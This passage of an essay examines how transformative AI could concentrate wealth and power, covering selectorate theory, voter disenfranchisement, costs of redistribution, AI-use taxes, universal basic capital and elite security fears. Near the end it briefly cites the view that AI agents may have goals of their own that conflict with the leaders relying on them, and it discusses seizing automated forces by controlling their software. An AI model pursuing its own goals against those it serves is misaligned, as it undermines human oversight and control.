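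Goldstein and Salib's argument about elections is better. It relies on selectorate theory, which explains policy by how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A dictator who needs only twenty generals can give each of them a mansion. An elected president who needs tens of millions of voters can't afford that, but can win them over more cheaply with things everyone can use, such as roads and schools. The theory doesn't require these voters to have jobs. Goldstein and Salib argue that if one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to take its wealth and share it out.

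They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but didn't foresee how liberal societies would respond to them. But workers in Marx's time could strike, and governments needed them as soldiers. Liberal institutions may have responded so well partly because of that pressure, which AI could remove.

The argument also depends on people keeping the vote. Goldstein and Salib say that taking it away would require either broad consent or a coup. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after a new state constitution imposed literacy and property tests. White landowners still needed Black workers, but the landowners' allies controlled the state, and the federal government didn't intervene. The vote protected people only while someone was willing to enforce their right to it. A coup today requires soldiers who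 will obey, but with automated forces, it might require only control of the software.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that societies could deal with such problems as they appeared, because the change would be slow and AI could help. That is plausible if voters act while they still have power. Irwin and colleagues therefore want governments to pass new taxes on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

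### What would generosity cost?

An elite might be so rich that it could support everyone with a tiny share of its income. Giving $10,000 a year to each of 8 billion people would cost $80 trillion, about two-thirds of the roughly $120 trillion the world now produces each year at market exchange rates. If output were a hundred times larger, the same payments would take about 0.7 percent of it.

Two-thirds of one percent is still close to the UN's target for foreign aid, which most donors miss. But an elite that gave only the donors' 2025 average of 0.26% could pay everyone about $3,900 a year, well above the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. An elite no more generous than today's donors could keep people out of extreme poverty if prices didn't rise and it kept giving the same share as it grew richer. The donors' own share fell as they grew richer, from about 0.5% in the early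 1960s.

Abundance could also give a selfish elite a reason to share its wealth. In the example with a 2% chance of revolt, the elite would gain by spending less than 2% of its wealth to remove the danger. Giving everyone $10,000 would cost less than that if the elite's wealth equalled the larger economy's entire output. But the payments would have to prevent the revolt, and people with enough to eat might still rebel if a few families owned nearly everything and allowed them no say in government.

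*Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* cautiously supports the idea that people are more likely to be kind when it takes little sacrifice. It argues that moral circles have expanded mainly because of practical advantages and disadvantages, with principled altruism playing only a modest part. People know that factory-farmed chickens suffer, for example, but seem to respond mostly to price. Its author has the impression that growing wealth has slightly improved how people treat animals, while growing intelligence has not. If so, a rich elite might do good deeds that required little sacrifice and stop when they required more.

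Timing is a more serious difficulty. At 3% growth a year, the world economy would take about 156 years to become a hundred times larger. Even at 30% it would take almost 18 years, and people could lose their jobs long before then. Irwin and colleagues warn of a repeat of the "Engels' pause", the period from about 1790 to 1830 when output per worker in Britain rose quickly but real wages stagnated.

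Abundance might not last either. Duvenaud accepts that keeping people alive may be very cheap, and expects a long period in which they live in luxury while the machine economy grows. He worries about what happens once that growth makes land or energy scarce. A family's acre might then look like a selfish waste of space that could hold millions of digital minds, even to those who neither hate nor fear the family.

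### A payment or a share

Growiec and colleagues compare many ways of sharing the wealth. They expect that once AI software can do all essential work, it will become plentiful and growth will depend mainly on the chips and robots that run it. The owners of this hardware would then receive almost all income, and taxes on wages would raise almost nothing. In the United States, ownership of company shares already has a Gini coefficient above 0.9, where 1 means one person owns everything.

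They conclude that only policies aimed at this capital could greatly reduce inequality. A government could tax it and pay everyone a universal basic income, or it could give everyone some of the capital itself (universal basic capital). A person might receive the same amount under either policy, but a basic income is easier to take away, because a parliament can cut it in an annual budget but would have to confiscate people's shares to take back the capital.

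Ownership is still only as secure as the courts and police that enforce it. It can also become less important even if owners keep all their property. Duvenaud notes that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing the use of AI. At a rate of 10%, a company that sold a consumer $1 worth of AI output would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the consumer used it. Collecting the tax where AI is used matters because most countries have no leading AI company. A person in Kenya who lost her job to an American system could not vote in American elections, but her own government could at least tax the system's use in Kenya. The tax would not help if the owners could withdraw the system from any country that tried to collect it.

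### Would the elite feel safe?

Half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, up from 37% in 2021. The experiments by Granulo and his colleagues suggest that trust in democracy may fall too. Worry and distrust do not amount to revolt, but they could grow if many people lost their jobs.

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei told billionaires that they should support a well-designed tax because they would otherwise get a bad one designed by a mob. This gives them a reason to share only while the mob can vote or do damage. He also defended the tax on moral grounds, and wrote that he and Anthropic's other founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge suggests that some members of a future elite might be generous without being forced, but the founders have yet to pay most of it, and we can't assume that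 their rivals would do the same.

Those rivals might frighten an elite more than the public does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a leading country or company could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping regulation. Others would then have a reason to attack before the advantage became permanent. Cyber-attacks would be especially attractive because they can give the attacker control of the systems they disable. An elite with automated guards would have to worry that someone else could take command of those guards.

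Rivalry used to benefit ordinary people when it made rulers need more soldiers and workers. If machines did the fighting, rivalry might give each elite a reason to spend money on chips and weapons rather than on people. Goldstein and Salib add that AI agents may have goals of their own, which could bring them into conflict with the leaders who rely on them.

AI might also help individuals to cause mass harm. Goldstein and Salib cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that new technology may make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens to obtain. They suggest that leaders might then have more to fear from citizens, and so more reason to promise lasting redistribution. Such a promise could placate an organised movement, whose leaders can call off a revolt in return for a good offer, but it would not stop someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible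 whatever the elite paid. If only one person in a million were like this, there would be about 8,000 of them in the world.

The false-alarm formula shows how such a danger could affect everyone else. Suppose the elite gains 0.1 from cooperating with an ordinary person and loses a million, in the same units, from failing to detect a mass killer. Suspicion is then the better policy towards anyone whose chance of being a killer is above one in ten million. If 8,000 of 8 billion people are killers, the average person's chance is one in a million, which is ten times that threshold.

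An elite might try to find the killers with automated surveillance. Suppose the system caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 7,900 killers and 80 million harmless people, so about one suspect in 10,000 would be dangerous. An elite that ignored the error rate could easily believe it had 80 million enemies.
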